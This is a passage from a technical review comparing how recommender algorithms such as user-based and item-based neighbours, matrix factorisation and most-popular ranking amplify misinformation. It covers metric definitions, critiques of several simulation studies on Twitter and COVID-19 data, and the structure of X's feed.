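Here N is the intended length of the list, so the metric runs from 0 to 1, and a user who receives three false items among ten has a count of 0.3. Jakobsen and colleagues use the same name in their simulation for the average number of false items recommended to each user, so their figures, which are above 10, cannot be compared with these shares.

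The count depends heavily on how many false items there are to recommend. A count of 0.3 would be low for the PolitiFact stories, about average for the health stories and alarming for a newspaper's website. The misinformation ratio difference therefore compares the list with a reference. Fernández and colleagues compare it with what each user shared in the past, and Pathak and colleagues write their formula as

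MRD = (1/T) · Σ [Mₜ(u) − Mᵣ(u)], summed over the T users

where Mₜ(u) is the false share of user u's history and Mᵣ(u) is the false share of u's recommendations. A negative value means that recommendations contain more falsehood than histories, which is amplification.

Jakobsen and colleagues kept the name but changed the order of subtraction and the baseline. They subtract the share of false items in the whole system from the share of false items in the recommendations, so a positive value in their study means amplification.

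Suppose 20% of a user's history is false, 30% of their recommendation list is false, and 10% of all content is false. The history-based version gives 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, and the system-based version gives 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20. Both results indicate amplification, but anyone who compared them without checking the definitions would conclude that the studies disagreed.

Reversing one of the signs does not make the two versions equivalent, because they compare the list with different references and can lead to different conclusions. If the list were 15% false, it would have a smaller share of false items than the user's history but a larger share than the system as a whole. Both versions would give +0.05, which means a reduction in the history-based version and an amplification in the system-based version.

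A recommendation list can validly be compared with either the user's history or the system as a whole. The first comparison shows whether the recommender gives people more falsehood than they already share, and the second shows whether it favours false items over others. If someone shares mostly hoaxes, their list could contain a smaller proportion of hoaxes than their history but still far more than a random selection would.

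### One recommendation each in the running example

In the running example, user-based nearest neighbours recommends these items when each user receives one recommendation and ties go to the item that comes first alphabetically.

| User | False share of history | Recommended item | False share of list | History minus list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | x (false) | 1 | −1 |
| u2 | 1/3 | c | 0 | +0.33 |
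| u3 | 1/3 | b | 0 | +0.33 |
| u4 | 0 | c | 0 | 0 |
| u5 | 0 | f | 0 | 0 |
| u6 | 0 | d | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.111 | | 0.167 | −0.056 |

The count is 0.167 and the history-based ratio difference is −0.056, a slight amplification. That average combines a worse result for user u1, who had never shared anything false but receives the false item, with apparent improvements for users u2 and u3. Those two appear to improve only because x is the one false item in the catalogue and both have already shared it, so no recommender could offer it to them again.

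The baselines help to show how much of this is due to personalisation.

| Method | Misinformation count | History minus list | List minus catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based neighbours | 0.167 | −0.056 | +0.042 |
| Random, on average | 0.133 | −0.022 | +0.008 |
| Most popular | 0 | +0.111 | −0.125 |

Random recommendation has a negative history-based difference even though it doesn't favour any item, so a negative value alone doesn't show that an algorithm favours false items. The user-based neighbours algorithm exceeds the random count by only 0.033, a difference that comes from one recommendation to one person.

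Most-popular recommendation looks safest because three users chose each of a, c and e, while only two chose x. Suppose two more accounts join and share only x. This makes x the most popular item, with four sharers, so most-popular recommendation offers it to u1, u4, u5 and u6. Among the original six users, the count rises from 0 to 0.667 and the history-based difference falls from +0.111 to −0.556, which makes most-popular recommendation the worst method. User-based neighbours still recommends the same items to these six users, because the new accounts have nothing in common with users who have not already shared x.

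The labels can also change the result. Suppose x and g come from the same unreliable site, but g is accurate. Labelling by source counts both as false. The average false share of the histories then rises to 0.167, because u6 had shared g, while the count stays at 0.167. The ratio difference falls to 0, so the measured amplification disappears, although every user receives the same item as before.

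### Misinformation Gini and credit for corrections

The count would be the same whether a recommender gave everyone the same hoax or gave each person a different one. Fernández and colleagues' third metric, misinformation Gini, is meant to distinguish these cases. They count how often the system recommended each false item, add one entry for all other items combined, and measure how evenly the recommendations are spread over these entries.

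The usual Gini index measures inequality. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.gini_index*, a page of software documentation, describes it as 0 when a system recommends every item equally often and 1 when inequality is extreme. Misinformation Gini works in the opposite direction, so higher values mean a more even spread. The published figures fit 1 minus the usual index:

MG = 1 − Σ (2j − n − 1) · p(j) / (n − 1), summed over the n entries

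Here p(j) is an item's share of all recommendations, and j is its rank from least to most recommended. Suppose 40 of 100 recommendations are for four false items. The score is 0.5 if each false item receives ten recommendations, and 0.2 if one receives all 40.

The score is 0 if no recommendation is false, but also if all 100 are for the same hoax. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the number of false recommendations is also low.

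None of these metrics gives a recommender credit for recommending corrections. Hornig and colleagues score each video as 1 if it promotes misinformation, −1 if it debunks it and 0 if it is neutral. Their normalised score is the average over the list. Another score, SERP-MS, gives more weight to items near the top:

SERP-MS = Σ x(r) · (n − r + 1) / (n(n + 1)/2), summed over the ranks r from 1 to n

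where x(r) is the label of the item at rank r. If item d in the running example is a fact-check of x, u1's original list of x, d and e has a normalised score of 0 and a SERP-MS of 0.17. The diversified list of x, f and e, from which maximal marginal relevance had removed the fact-check, scores 0.33 and 0.5. The misinformation count is one in three for both lists.

A list can get a normalised score of 0 with ten neutral videos, or with five that promote a conspiracy theory and five that debunk it. In Hornig and colleagues' test every algorithm had a negative score, as expected from a catalogue with twice as many debunking videos as promoting ones. Item-based neighbours scored below −0.15 on both measures and user-based neighbours scored similarly, while plain matrix factorisation and random recommendation did not score below −0.05. Most-popular recommendation also scored lower than plain matrix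 factorisation. A lower score can come from recommending more debunking videos or fewer promoting ones, so these results don't show that the neighbour methods spread less misinformation. The viewing records also came from automated accounts rather than ordinary viewers.

### Twitter users who had shared COVID-19 misinformation

Fernández and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to measure how different collaborative filtering algorithms amplify misinformation. They started with 476 tweets that fact-checkers had labelled false, then identified the users who had posted them and a random sample of up to 20 users who had retweeted each one. They downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each user and kept items in English. Items not labelled false also had to contain a link. The final data cover 2,921 users, 1,014,004 items and 1,116,658 interactions, where an interaction is a user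 posting or retweeting an item.

Every user had shared between one and 15 false items, usually among hundreds of others. To study users with a higher proportion of false items, the team discarded items until 20%, 50% or 80% of each user's history was false. A user with three false items and 300 neutral ones would keep all three false items and 12 neutral ones to reach 20%, or three neutral ones to reach 50%.

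They trained matrix factorisation, both neighbour methods and the two baselines on each version of the data. The table shows the misinformation count for lists of ten, with typical settings for each algorithm. The second column is the actual average share of false items in the histories, calculated by adding the count and the ratio difference.

| Target false share | Average in histories | Random | Most popular | Matrix factorisation | Item-based neighbours | User-based neighbours |
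|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None set | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.054 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.026 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.063 | 0.213 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.131 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.112 | 0.235 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.757 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.627 | 0.766 |

Once Fernández and colleagues had set a target share of false items, most-popular recommendation gave users only false items, and matrix factorisation was almost as bad. The neighbour methods kept the count below 0.25 for the 20% and 50% targets. The researchers attribute the difference to popularity bias, since matrix factorisation tends to favour popular items. They conclude that reducing the influence of popularity would reduce misinformation.

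The two worst methods differed in how many distinct hoaxes they recommended. At the 20% target, most-popular recommendation had a Misinformation Gini of 0.012 because it recommended the same few hoaxes to everyone, while matrix factorisation recommended a much wider range and had a Misinformation Gini of 0.222.

The algorithms rank differently in the top row, where nobody had discarded any items. User-based neighbours recommended the most misinformation, at 5.4% of each list, followed by matrix factorisation at 4.0%. Most-popular recommendation gave almost none. The history-based ratio difference was −0.022 for user-based neighbours, which means they amplified misinformation slightly, and +0.020 for item-based neighbours, which means they reduced it.

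Item-based neighbours is also a real case where the two versions of the ratio difference disagree. False items made up 1.3% of its lists, about 3% of users' histories and roughly 0.1% of the catalogue. The recommender therefore suggested proportionally fewer false items than users already shared, but about ten times as many as a random selection would have.

List length also affects the results. When the team extended the lists from ten items to 20, the count for most-popular recommendation rose from 0.002 to 0.098, because about two of the next ten items were false. The algorithm's ratio difference fell from +0.030 to −0.065, so it went from reducing misinformation to amplifying it.

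### How resampling made false items popular

The share of false items in most-popular recommendations rose from 0.2% to 100%, although the algorithm stayed the same and, at the 20% target, so did all but two of the users. The rise came from the interactions the team discarded. Only 3% of the original interactions remained at the 20% target, and fewer than 1% at the 50% target.

The published figures allow an estimate of how many false and neutral items remained. At the 50% target there were 5,761 items, and 13.1% of random recommendations were false, which implies about 750 false items and 5,000 neutral ones. Half of the 10,084 interactions involved false items. On average, almost seven people had shared each false item, compared with about one for each neutral item. Hardly any neutral item had been shared by more than one person, so the ten most popular items were bound to be false.

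The choice of users contributed to this, because the team found people through the false tweets they had retweeted, so groups of users had false items in common from the start. Discarding neutral items then removed most of the other items they shared. The popularity of false items in the resampled data therefore comes largely from how the team built the data, so it is not evidence that false stories become popular quickly on social media. Fernández and colleagues consider the result realistic because such stories often do, and that may be true of some platforms at some times.

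Everyone in the data had shared some COVID-19 misinformation, so the study cannot show how often an algorithm introduces false items to people like u1, who had shared none. The team also used the limit of 20 retweeters per tweet to avoid collecting people from the same social circle, because it wanted to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of people's connections. This was sensible for comparing algorithms, but it makes the data less suitable for testing whether misinformation circulates among like-minded users.

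Users had filled only 0.038% of the interaction matrix, compared with the 4% to 6% that Fernández and colleagues give as standard for recommender research. On average, 1.1 people had shared each item, so most items could not link one user to another, and a similarity score might depend on one or two items that both users had shared.

At the 80% target, each user had only two items left on average. A user with two items cannot have a history that is 80% false, which explains why the real average was close to 99%. The neighbour methods may also have failed to find ten items for every user. The count divides by ten even when a list is shorter, so each unfilled place is treated as a true item. For the other three methods, the count and the ratio difference add up to the average false share of the histories, but for the neighbour methods the sum is well below that share. If unfilled places explain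 the gap, about 79% of the items recommended by the item-based neighbour method were false, and about 93% for the user-based method, compared with 63% and 77% according to the counts.

### Accuracy, settings and a second round

Fernández and colleagues used all the interactions for training and held none back to test whether users would have wanted the recommended items. They did this because data was scarce, and they acknowledge that they could not measure the effect on accuracy. Without such a test, an algorithm can look safe because it recommends true items that nobody wants. For example, random recommendation had the lowest or nearly the lowest count for every target except 80%, although no service would use it. Pathak and colleagues avoided this problem by holding back each user's most recent share and checking how high the recommender ranked it.

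A held-out test can also show that an algorithm is working badly. In Hornig and colleagues' study, both neighbour methods scored above 0.9 out of 1 for ranking quality, while plain matrix factorisation scored below 0.2, in the same group as random recommendation. The poor misinformation scores for matrix factorisation may therefore be weak evidence about a version that predicts people's choices well.

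Because Fernández and colleagues could not tune their algorithms for accuracy, they tried a range of settings. The settings hardly affected the results for item-based neighbours but considerably changed those for user-based neighbours.

| User-based neighbours | No target | 20% target | 50% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neighbours | 0.057 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.772 |
| 50 neighbours | 0.055 | 0.213 | 0.235 | 0.766 |
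| 10 neighbours | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.469 |

Reducing the number of neighbours from 100 to 10 cut the count by four fifths at the 20% target and by a third in the original data. Giving the most similar neighbours more weight had a similar effect. Raising the similarities to the third power, which shrinks weak similarities much more than strong ones, reduced the count at the 20% target from 0.242 to 0.052.

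In these data, relying more on the most similar users led to fewer false recommendations, contrary to the worry about like-minded users. Fernández and colleagues explain that a large neighbourhood behaves like a popularity ranking, because adding up many people's choices favours the items most of them shared. In the resampled data, those items were false. Shorter lists could account for part of the fall, since ten neighbours have shared fewer items than 100. The smaller reduction in the original data is better evidence, because users there had shared about 380 items each and even ten neighbours could usually fill a list.

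For matrix factorisation, the effect of the settings depended on the data. Reducing the number of features from 100 to 20 lowered the count from 0.077 to 0.015 in the original data, but raised it from 0.907 to 0.997 at the 20% target. Using fewer features to limit misinformation could therefore make it slightly worse on a platform where false items were already popular.

The team also tried a second round of recommendation at the 20% target. They assumed that every user accepted the first three items on their list, then retrained the algorithms with those items added to the users' histories.

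| | Matrix factorisation | User-based neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.984 | 0.213 |
| Second round, after users accepted items from user-based neighbours | 0.658 | 0.355 |
| Second round, after users accepted items from matrix factorisation | 0.988 | 0.762 |

User-based neighbours recommended more misinformation in the second round in both cases, but the increase was much larger when matrix factorisation had supplied the first round. Matrix factorisation recommended less misinformation after users had accepted items from user-based neighbours, probably because those items included neutral ones that now had more than one sharer. An algorithm's misinformation count therefore depends partly on which recommender people used before it. A platform that replaced matrix factorisation with user-based neighbours would still train the new system on choices the old one had encouraged.

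The second round assumes that people accept false items as readily as true ones and pass nothing on to each other. Other researchers can test different assumptions, because Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador publicly released the data and code in *RecSysMisInfo* with the version of the study published at a web science conference in 2024.

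## Simulating the spread of false items among similar users

A false item in one recommendation list reaches one person. It spreads only if that person acts on it and the action makes other people more likely to receive it. Researchers cannot measure this spread by counting false items in lists, so they simulate what users do next.

### Four steps from one user to the next

User-based nearest neighbours could pass a false item through a group like this:

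1. A few users engage with the item. In the running example, u2 and u3 have shared x.
2. The recommender looks for people with similar records. It gives u1 a similarity of 0.5 with each of them.
3. It recommends the item to those people. For u1, x scores 1.0 and comes first.
4. Some of them accept it, which makes their records more like those of the earlier sharers. If u1 accepts x and nobody else does anything, u1's similarity to u2 and u3 rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

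The cycle then repeats with a stronger link, so the next hoax that u2 or u3 shares is more likely to reach u1. But x now also has a third sharer, and u1 has an item in common with u5 from the other group. This raises the score of x for u5 from 0.2 to 0.37, so the step that strengthens the link within the group also makes it easier for x to spread outside it.

The process can fail at any step. If the people who share x have no other recorded choices, or none that overlap with other users' choices, the recommender finds no new neighbours to pass x to. A true item can outscore x, or the service can filter x out. If u1 ignores the recommendation, u1's record does not change. Disbelief does not stop the process if the user clicks anyway.

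None of these steps depends on the item being false, so true and false items can spread differently in a simulation only if they differ in who shares them or how readily people accept them.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How algorithms diffuse and amplify misinformation* distinguishes two ways a post can spread through a network. Users can share it with their contacts, or an algorithm can recommend it to users with similar interests. Simulations combine these routes in different ways, and some that researchers cite as evidence about recommendation mostly model sharing between contacts.

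### Seven recommenders and three models of sharing

Pathak and colleagues combined real records of what people shared on Twitter with simulated sharing. They needed data on who followed whom and found only two suitable public datasets. Both include only users who had shared at least eight of the labelled stories.

| | PolitiFact | Health stories |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,028 | 5,406 |
| Follow links between them | 3,021 | 4,102 |
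| Stories | 542 | 1,690 |
| Shares | 20,265 | 120,124 |
| Shares of false stories | 56% | 25% |

The team tested user-based neighbours, item-based neighbours, matrix factorisation, and random and most-popular recommendation. They also tested a content-based method, which compares a story's words with those of stories the user has shared, and social matrix factorisation, which pulls the numbers learned for each user towards those of the people they follow.

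Each recommender produced a list of ten stories for every user. The team then took one false story at a time and assumed that everyone who had it in their list shared it. From these starting users, the story spread along follow links under one of three models:

- In the independent cascade model, each new sharer has one chance to persuade each follower. The usual probability is 1 divided by the number of accounts that the follower follows.
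- In the linear threshold model, a user shares the story once the proportion of followed accounts that have shared it reaches a personal threshold, usually drawn at random between 0 and 1.
- The node profile threshold model adds a test based on how similar the user's latest share is to their earlier ones. At each step, 0.1% of users also adopt the story spontaneously.

The outcome is the expected spread, which is the percentage of users who have shared the story by the end, averaged over 100 runs. This percentage includes the starting users.

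Collaborative filtering put more false stories into the recommendation lists than most-popular recommendation did in both datasets. It also predicted what users would share next better in the health data, though most-popular recommendation was also among the best predictors in the PolitiFact data. But in the simulations, false stories spread further under most-popular recommendation in both datasets.

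| Expected spread | PolitiFact: threshold | PolitiFact: cascade | PolitiFact: profile | Health: threshold | Health: cascade | Health: profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 52.4% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 28.0% | 46.0% | 54.5% |
| Social matrix factorisation | 36.0% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Matrix factorisation | 14.9% | 56.3% | 51.3% | 1.9% | 40.8% | 38.1% |
| User-based neighbours | 13.9% | 54.6% | 51.6% | 1.8% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
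| Item-based neighbours | 12.0% | 52.4% | 50.9% | 1.8% | 38.4% | 38.2% |
| Content-based | 7.3% | 48.0% | 50.3% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |

Both results can hold because the misinformation count adds up all the false items in a list, while expected spread measures one false item at a time. Suppose 1,000 users each receive ten recommendations. One method gives every user three false stories, drawn evenly from 300 hoaxes, so each hoax starts with ten users. Another gives one hoax to 400 users and recommends no other false stories. The misinformation count is 0.3 for the first method and only 0.04 for the second, but the second method's hoax starts with 40 times as many users as each hoax in the first.

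The numbers of starting users in the study fit this explanation. Most-popular recommendation gave a false story an average of 417 starting users in the PolitiFact data (41% of all users) and 1,437 in the health data (27%). Social matrix factorisation averaged 188 in the PolitiFact data and 5,256 in the health data, where it recommended the same popular stories to almost everyone. False stories there reached an average of 97% of users before anyone passed them on.

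In the threshold model, most of the spread under most-popular recommendation therefore happened at the start. Sharing between followers added about 12 percentage points in the PolitiFact data and one or two in the health data, which had less than one follow link per user. These figures depend more on the assumption that everyone shares any false story they receive than on the model of sharing.

Expected spread also leaves out how many different hoaxes are circulating. In the invented example, the method that recommends 300 hoaxes makes 3,000 false recommendations, while the other makes 400. Even if nobody passed anything on, the first method would cause more than seven times as many false shares. The finding that popularity-based methods contribute most to diffusion describes how far a typical recommended hoax spreads. Ranking the methods by total false shares could give a different order.

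The three models differ in ways that are hard to explain. Suppose a user follows four accounts, two of which have shared a story. With the usual settings, the user shares it with probability 0.44 in the cascade model and 0.5 in the threshold model. Yet the cascade model produced far more spread, perhaps because of other implementation details. In the profile model, the last four methods in the health data were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Spontaneous adoption may have hidden most of the differences between them.

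Pathak and colleagues also separated "superspreaders", defined in their main analysis as users whose past shares were at least 60% false, from everyone else. The PolitiFact data had 636 superspreaders, but the health data had only 92. In the PolitiFact data, collaborative filtering recommended many false stories to superspreaders. For other users, up to about 30% of the recommended stories were false, close to the proportion in their own histories. This is what we would expect if the method mostly reproduced users' existing habits.

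To measure how much each group contributed to the spread, the team removed that group's starting users and reran the simulation. Superspreaders contributed more than the other users in the PolitiFact data but less in the health data, where the other users far outnumbered them. Superspreaders also contributed less per user in the health data, so the difference in group size doesn't fully explain the result.

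People in these groups have similar proportions of false stories in their histories, but not necessarily similar tastes. One superspreader may share vaccine hoaxes and another election hoaxes, with no stories in common. Stories also spread beyond the starting users through follow links rather than by similarity. The study therefore shows how recommendation can give a hoax a head start, but it doesn't test whether similar users pass hoaxes to each other through the recommender.

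A later analysis, *Analyzing the interplay between diversity of news recommendations*, used two Twitter datasets. It found that collaborative and content-based lists were more diverse than popularity-based and network-based ones and led to less spread. Diversity may not be the cause, because a method that recommends the same few popular stories to everyone will also give each story many starting users.

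### A simulated network with bots and influencers

Jakobsen and colleagues let the recommender learn from users' reactions as the simulation went on. They created 200 agents, of which 90% were regular users, 7% bots and 3% influencers. The agents had six followers on average and were more likely to follow others with similar preferences. The simulation began with 400 news items and a misinformation level of 10%, and ran for 600 steps. At each step, every agent received ten recommendations as well as posts from the accounts it followed.

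An agent becomes "exposed" when it encounters a false item and "infected" when it engages with one. After 40 steps, an agent can return to an earlier state. The infection rate is the share of agents infected at a given step. The table shows averages over five runs. The ratio difference is measured against the share of false items in the whole system.

| Recommender | Infection rate | Misinformation ratio difference | False items recommended per user |
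|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based | 0.263 | −0.012 | 11.1 |
| Item-based neighbours | 0.267 | −0.018 | 10.6 |
| User-based neighbours | 0.398 | +0.007 | 12.0 |
| Random | 0.405 | +0.002 | 12.0 |
| Most popular | 0.476 | +0.058 | 13.6 |

User-based neighbours and random recommendation produced infection rates only 0.7 percentage points apart, a difference that could easily be chance with five runs. Jakobsen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the user-based method groups naive users together, creating clusters in which misinformation spreads more easily.

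That hypothesis is reasonable, but the three metrics cannot test it because each is an average over the whole population. Testing it would require recording which agents were infected, how naive they were and whether they had received the item because of similar agents' choices. If such clusters did form, they did not raise the overall infection rate above that of random recommendation.

The infection rate counts infected agents, regardless of how many false items each has engaged with, so it could even fall when false items stay within a small group. Suppose agents engage with 20 false items in 40 steps. If 20 different agents engage with one each, 10% of the population is infected. If five agents engage with four each, the rate is only 2.5%, although those five are closer to being in an echo chamber.

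This matters for interpreting the low infection rate of item-based neighbours. The method recommended 12% fewer false items than random recommendation, but its infection rate was 34% lower. Fewer false recommendations may not explain all of that difference, and the rest may arise partly because false items were concentrated among fewer agents. The team instead suggests that the method focuses on the content itself and gets better at distinguishing high-quality from low-quality items. But item-based neighbours has no access to content, so it could separate true from false items only if different agents engaged with them.

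False items also started with an advantage because the team assumed that misinformation is more engaging. Each began with an engagement score of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for true items. Engagement then decayed by about 10% per step, so a new false item would take four steps to fall to a true item's starting score. Most-popular recommendation ranks items by recent engagement, so its poor result is partly due to the unequal starting scores. Running the simulation with equal scores would show how much of the result depends on them.

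The researchers chose the proportions of bots, influencers and misinformation from their own impressions of social media because they found too little published data. Agents' preferences and follow links never change. The simulation can show that item-based and user-based neighbours behave differently under these rules, but its infection rates are not estimates for any real platform.

### Coordinated content and ordinary users

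Accounts that act together to promote false items may also start their spread. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated whether content promoted this way reaches ordinary users. It measured the share of ordinary users' recommendation slots that the promoted content occupied, then subtracted the share in a matched run with the same users, items and recommender but no coordination. Both runs included the promoted items, so their availability alone does not explain the difference.

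The main experiments ran for 30 steps with 200 agents, 1,000 items and lists of ten. Each setting had ten pairs of runs. The data came from a news service, a film site and a music site. The "mixed" recommender combines popularity with the user's interests, freshness, quality and signals from collaborative filtering.

| Increase in promoted items' share of slots | Random | Most popular | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
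| News | 0.0 points | 2.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Films | 0.0 points | 14.1 points | 15.6 points |
| Music | 0.0 points | 47.0 points | 39.4 points |

So coordination worked only when the recommender responded to other users' activity, and its effect depended heavily on the data. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated listening to the same artists makes the music data more sensitive to coordination, though they did not test this. The effect on the music data also shrank when they added ordinary users without adding coordinated activity.

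On the music data, coordination gained 25.9 percentage points under one version of matrix factorisation and 1.5 under another. The two versions differ in how training treats items a user has not chosen, so a finding about matrix factorisation may apply to only one way of training it.

The team also tested several changes to the ranking. Penalising items that had gained attention through synchronised activity reduced the promoted share in all six combinations of dataset and recommender, although the simulation assumed that the platform could detect such activity without error. Diversifying the lists increased the promoted share on average, because it can displace competing items without lowering the scores of the promoted ones. Similarly, diversification in the running example removed a fact-check and left the false item in first place.

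The promoted items in these simulations had no factual content, so they were neither true nor false. The system also recommended them to people who had no part in the campaign, whereas the popular worry is that misinformation spreads among like-minded users. The results show exposure to the items, not whether anyone would believe them.

### Recommending people who spread misinformation

A platform can also spread false content by recommending whom to follow or talk to. In *Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?*, Tommasel and Menczer (2022) studied this with 20,154 Twitter users who had posted about COVID-19 claims. They counted a user as a spreader if more than half of the user's labelled tweets were false. In the training data, 41% of users were spreaders, 49% were not, and the rest had posted exactly half false tweets among those labelled.

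The team applied six recommenders, each suggesting ten people to every user. In the simulation, users accepted every suggestion and dropped their oldest connection each time. At each step, a randomly chosen user consulted a fixed number of neighbours and, if they were all spreaders or all non-spreaders, adopted their status.

| Recommender | Spreaders among suggested people | Spreaders at the end |
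|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.2% | 4.2% |
| Content-based | 37.1% | 20.0% |
| Friends of friends | 19.6% | 36.7% |
| Shared contacts | 16.4% | 36.8% |
| Most popular | 16.4% | 36.6% |
| Matrix factorisation | 16.1% | 36.9% |

Without recommendations, 34.5% of users were spreaders at the end. The two methods that suggested the most spreaders ended with the fewest, even though they converted 52% of users to spreading for at least one step. Tommasel and Menczer explain that these methods scattered spreaders across the network, so they rarely surrounded anyone. Under this rule, spreaders also have to be well connected within a neighbourhood to convert people.

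The rule favours whichever group is larger. Suppose users consult three neighbours and 40% of the population are spreaders, mixed at random. A non-spreader changes with probability 0.4³, or about 0.06, and a spreader with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. The spreaders then dwindle because they are a minority. If they were the majority, the same recommender would help them take over, and the team acknowledges that the result would reverse.

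Spreaders generally received more suggestions of other spreaders than non-spreaders did. This is some evidence for the worry about like-minded users, and the team suggests that recommendations might strengthen echo chambers around spreaders. But even before any recommendation, 27% of spreaders' interactions were with other spreaders, compared with 16% for non-spreaders. A recommender that simply copied these habits would also produce a gap, so we need to check whether it widened the existing one.

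An experiment on Twitter's real system offers a partial check on simulations of this kind. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, ran 20 automated accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections. Half followed people Twitter suggested, and half followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. The first group's networks were dense and structurally looked like echo chambers, but they were more politically mixed than the second group's and offered fewer chances to see false election stories. Because the experiment compared the recommender with following retweets, it doesn't show that the recommender has no effect.

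### Comparing false items inside and outside a group

A direct test of the claim about like-minded users would compare how often false items reach people inside and outside the group that already shares them, then repeat the comparison under a baseline. The running example illustrates this with invented records, so its results are not evidence about real users. The table shows the share of recommendations that are false when each user receives one item.

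| Recommender | u1, u2 and u3 | u4, u5 and u6 |
|---|---|---|
| User-based neighbours | 1 in 3 | 0 |
| Random, on average | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Most popular | 0 | 0 |

User-based recommendation keeps x inside the group that has it, while random recommendation would more often send it outside. Part of this difference arises because u2 and u3 have already shared x and cannot receive it again. Of the four users who have not shared x, user-based recommendation sends it to the one inside the group and to none of the three outside. Random recommendation gives each of the four a one-in-five chance of receiving it.

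This would establish that x stays within its group, but not that its falsehood plays any role in this. Testing that requires comparing x with true items that have the same number of sharers, all from one group.

| Item | Already shared by | Reaches the third member | Reaches the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (false) | u2, u3 | yes | no |
| b (true) | u1, u2 | yes | no |
| d (true) | u4, u5 | yes | no |
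| f (true) | u4, u6 | yes | no |

In the example, all four items behave identically, so collaborative filtering passes a false item among like-minded users exactly as it passes comparable true ones. A study that reported only the row for x could accurately describe this as misinformation spreading in an echo chamber, but the description would be misleading.

With real data, researchers would also have to form the groups without using the false items. Otherwise, two people whose only common item is a hoax would count as like-minded because of it, and the test would be circular.

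Muñoz and colleagues came closest to this comparison, using their 275 disinformation accounts and 275 journalists from Spanish-speaking Twitter. They divided the tweets from 2019 to August 2022 into weeks. They then simulated which of ten recommended posts each user would retweet, giving posts near the top a higher chance. One experiment included all the accounts, and another allowed recommendations only among the disinformation accounts.

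| Average per week | Random | User-based neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Within the disinformation group: retweets from recommended users | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Within the disinformation group: web links shared per user | 49.9 | 53.6 |
| Across groups: connections from journalists to disinformation accounts | 3,225 | 2,515 |
| Across groups: disinformation accounts' posts shown to journalists | 27,215 | 26,882 |

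Compared with random recommendation, user-based neighbours increased retweeting inside the disinformation group by 8% and reduced journalists' connections to it by 22%. Journalists still saw almost as many of the group's posts as they did with random recommendation, so the content was hardly confined to the group, even though the first two changes are what one would expect if similarity kept it there.

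The pattern is uncertain for several reasons. The team does not report the same measures for journalists recommended only to each other, so it is unclear whether journalism would have gained just as much inside its own group. The labels apply to whole accounts, so some posts from disinformation accounts may have been true. The user-based method also predicted real retweets barely better than random recommendation, with an accuracy of 0.043 against 0.037. A version that captured people's tastes better might separate the groups more.

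Similarity between readers can also help identify unreliable sources. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (2020) describes a collaborative filtering method that also considers how politically varied a website's audience is. It suggested more trustworthy sites than standard collaborative filtering while keeping the suggestions relevant, and the improvement was largest for people who most often consumed misinformation. The result concerns websites rather than how individual stories spread, but it suggests that an item's popularity within one political camp should count for less than its popularity across several.

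### Why the studies rank the algorithms differently

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) warns that modelling choices strongly affect simulation results. Much of the disagreement here comes from the choice of which outcome to measure.

| Study | Outcome | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | False share of the list | Collaborative filtering and random | Content-based and social matrix factorisation |
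| Pathak and colleagues | Users reached by a typical false story | Most popular or social matrix factorisation | Content-based, with random also low |
| Jakobsen and colleagues | Agents who recently engaged with a false item | Most popular | Content-based |
| Li and colleagues | Extra slots for coordinated content | Most popular or mixed | Random |
| Tommasel and Menczer | Spreaders among suggested people | Random | Matrix factorisation |
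| Tommasel and Menczer | Spreaders at the end | Four methods almost equal | Random |
| Muñoz and colleagues | Disinformation accounts' posts shown to journalists | Random | A method that learns by trial and error |

Random recommendation ranks at both ends of the table, depending on the measure. It sends many different false items to a few people each, so no single item spreads widely. But over hundreds of steps, those items together reach a large part of the population, which raises the infection rate. When the system recommends people instead of items, random suggestions introduce users to many spreaders but rarely surround anyone with them.

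Pathak and colleagues and Jakobsen and colleagues found the same order for how much four methods spread false stories: most-popular, user-based, item-based and content-based, from most to least. The earlier study found this order in the PolitiFact data under all three models, and the later one found it in simulated infection rates. Jakobsen and colleagues nevertheless present their good result for item-based neighbours as a departure from Pathak and colleagues, who also found that collaborative filtering put many false stories into lists. The apparent conflict comes mainly from comparing the contents of lists in one study with infections in the other.

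The evidence on content-based methods conflicts more seriously. They performed best in both of those studies, but Muñoz and colleagues conclude that matching the text of posts strongly promotes disinformation networks. Their own figures only weakly support this. Word2Vec, the text-matching method they single out, was the most accurate of the 12 recommenders. Within the disinformation group, however, it produced fewer retweets from recommended users than random recommendation did (38.3 against 41.5). It also showed journalists fewer posts from that group.

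The starting popularity of false items explains much of the remaining difference between results. Most-popular recommendation spread misinformation widely in the PolitiFact data, where most shares were of false stories, and in the simulation that gave false items extra engagement. In the original COVID-19 data of Fernández and colleagues, before they discarded any items, it put almost no false items into lists of ten. Its rank among the methods therefore depends on how many people had shared the false items before the simulation began.

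## Evidence from recommenders in use on social platforms

In the simulations, one algorithm chooses all the recommendations. On a large social platform, collaborative filtering is one step in a longer process, and a different model usually decides the final order. This process is unusually easy to examine on X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed.

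### Where collaborative filtering sits in X's feed

In 2023, Twitter described a recommender with three stages. For each request, it picks about 1,500 candidate posts out of hundreds of millions. A neural network then scores and ranks them, and finally rules and filters adjust the result. On average, half of the feed came from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts.

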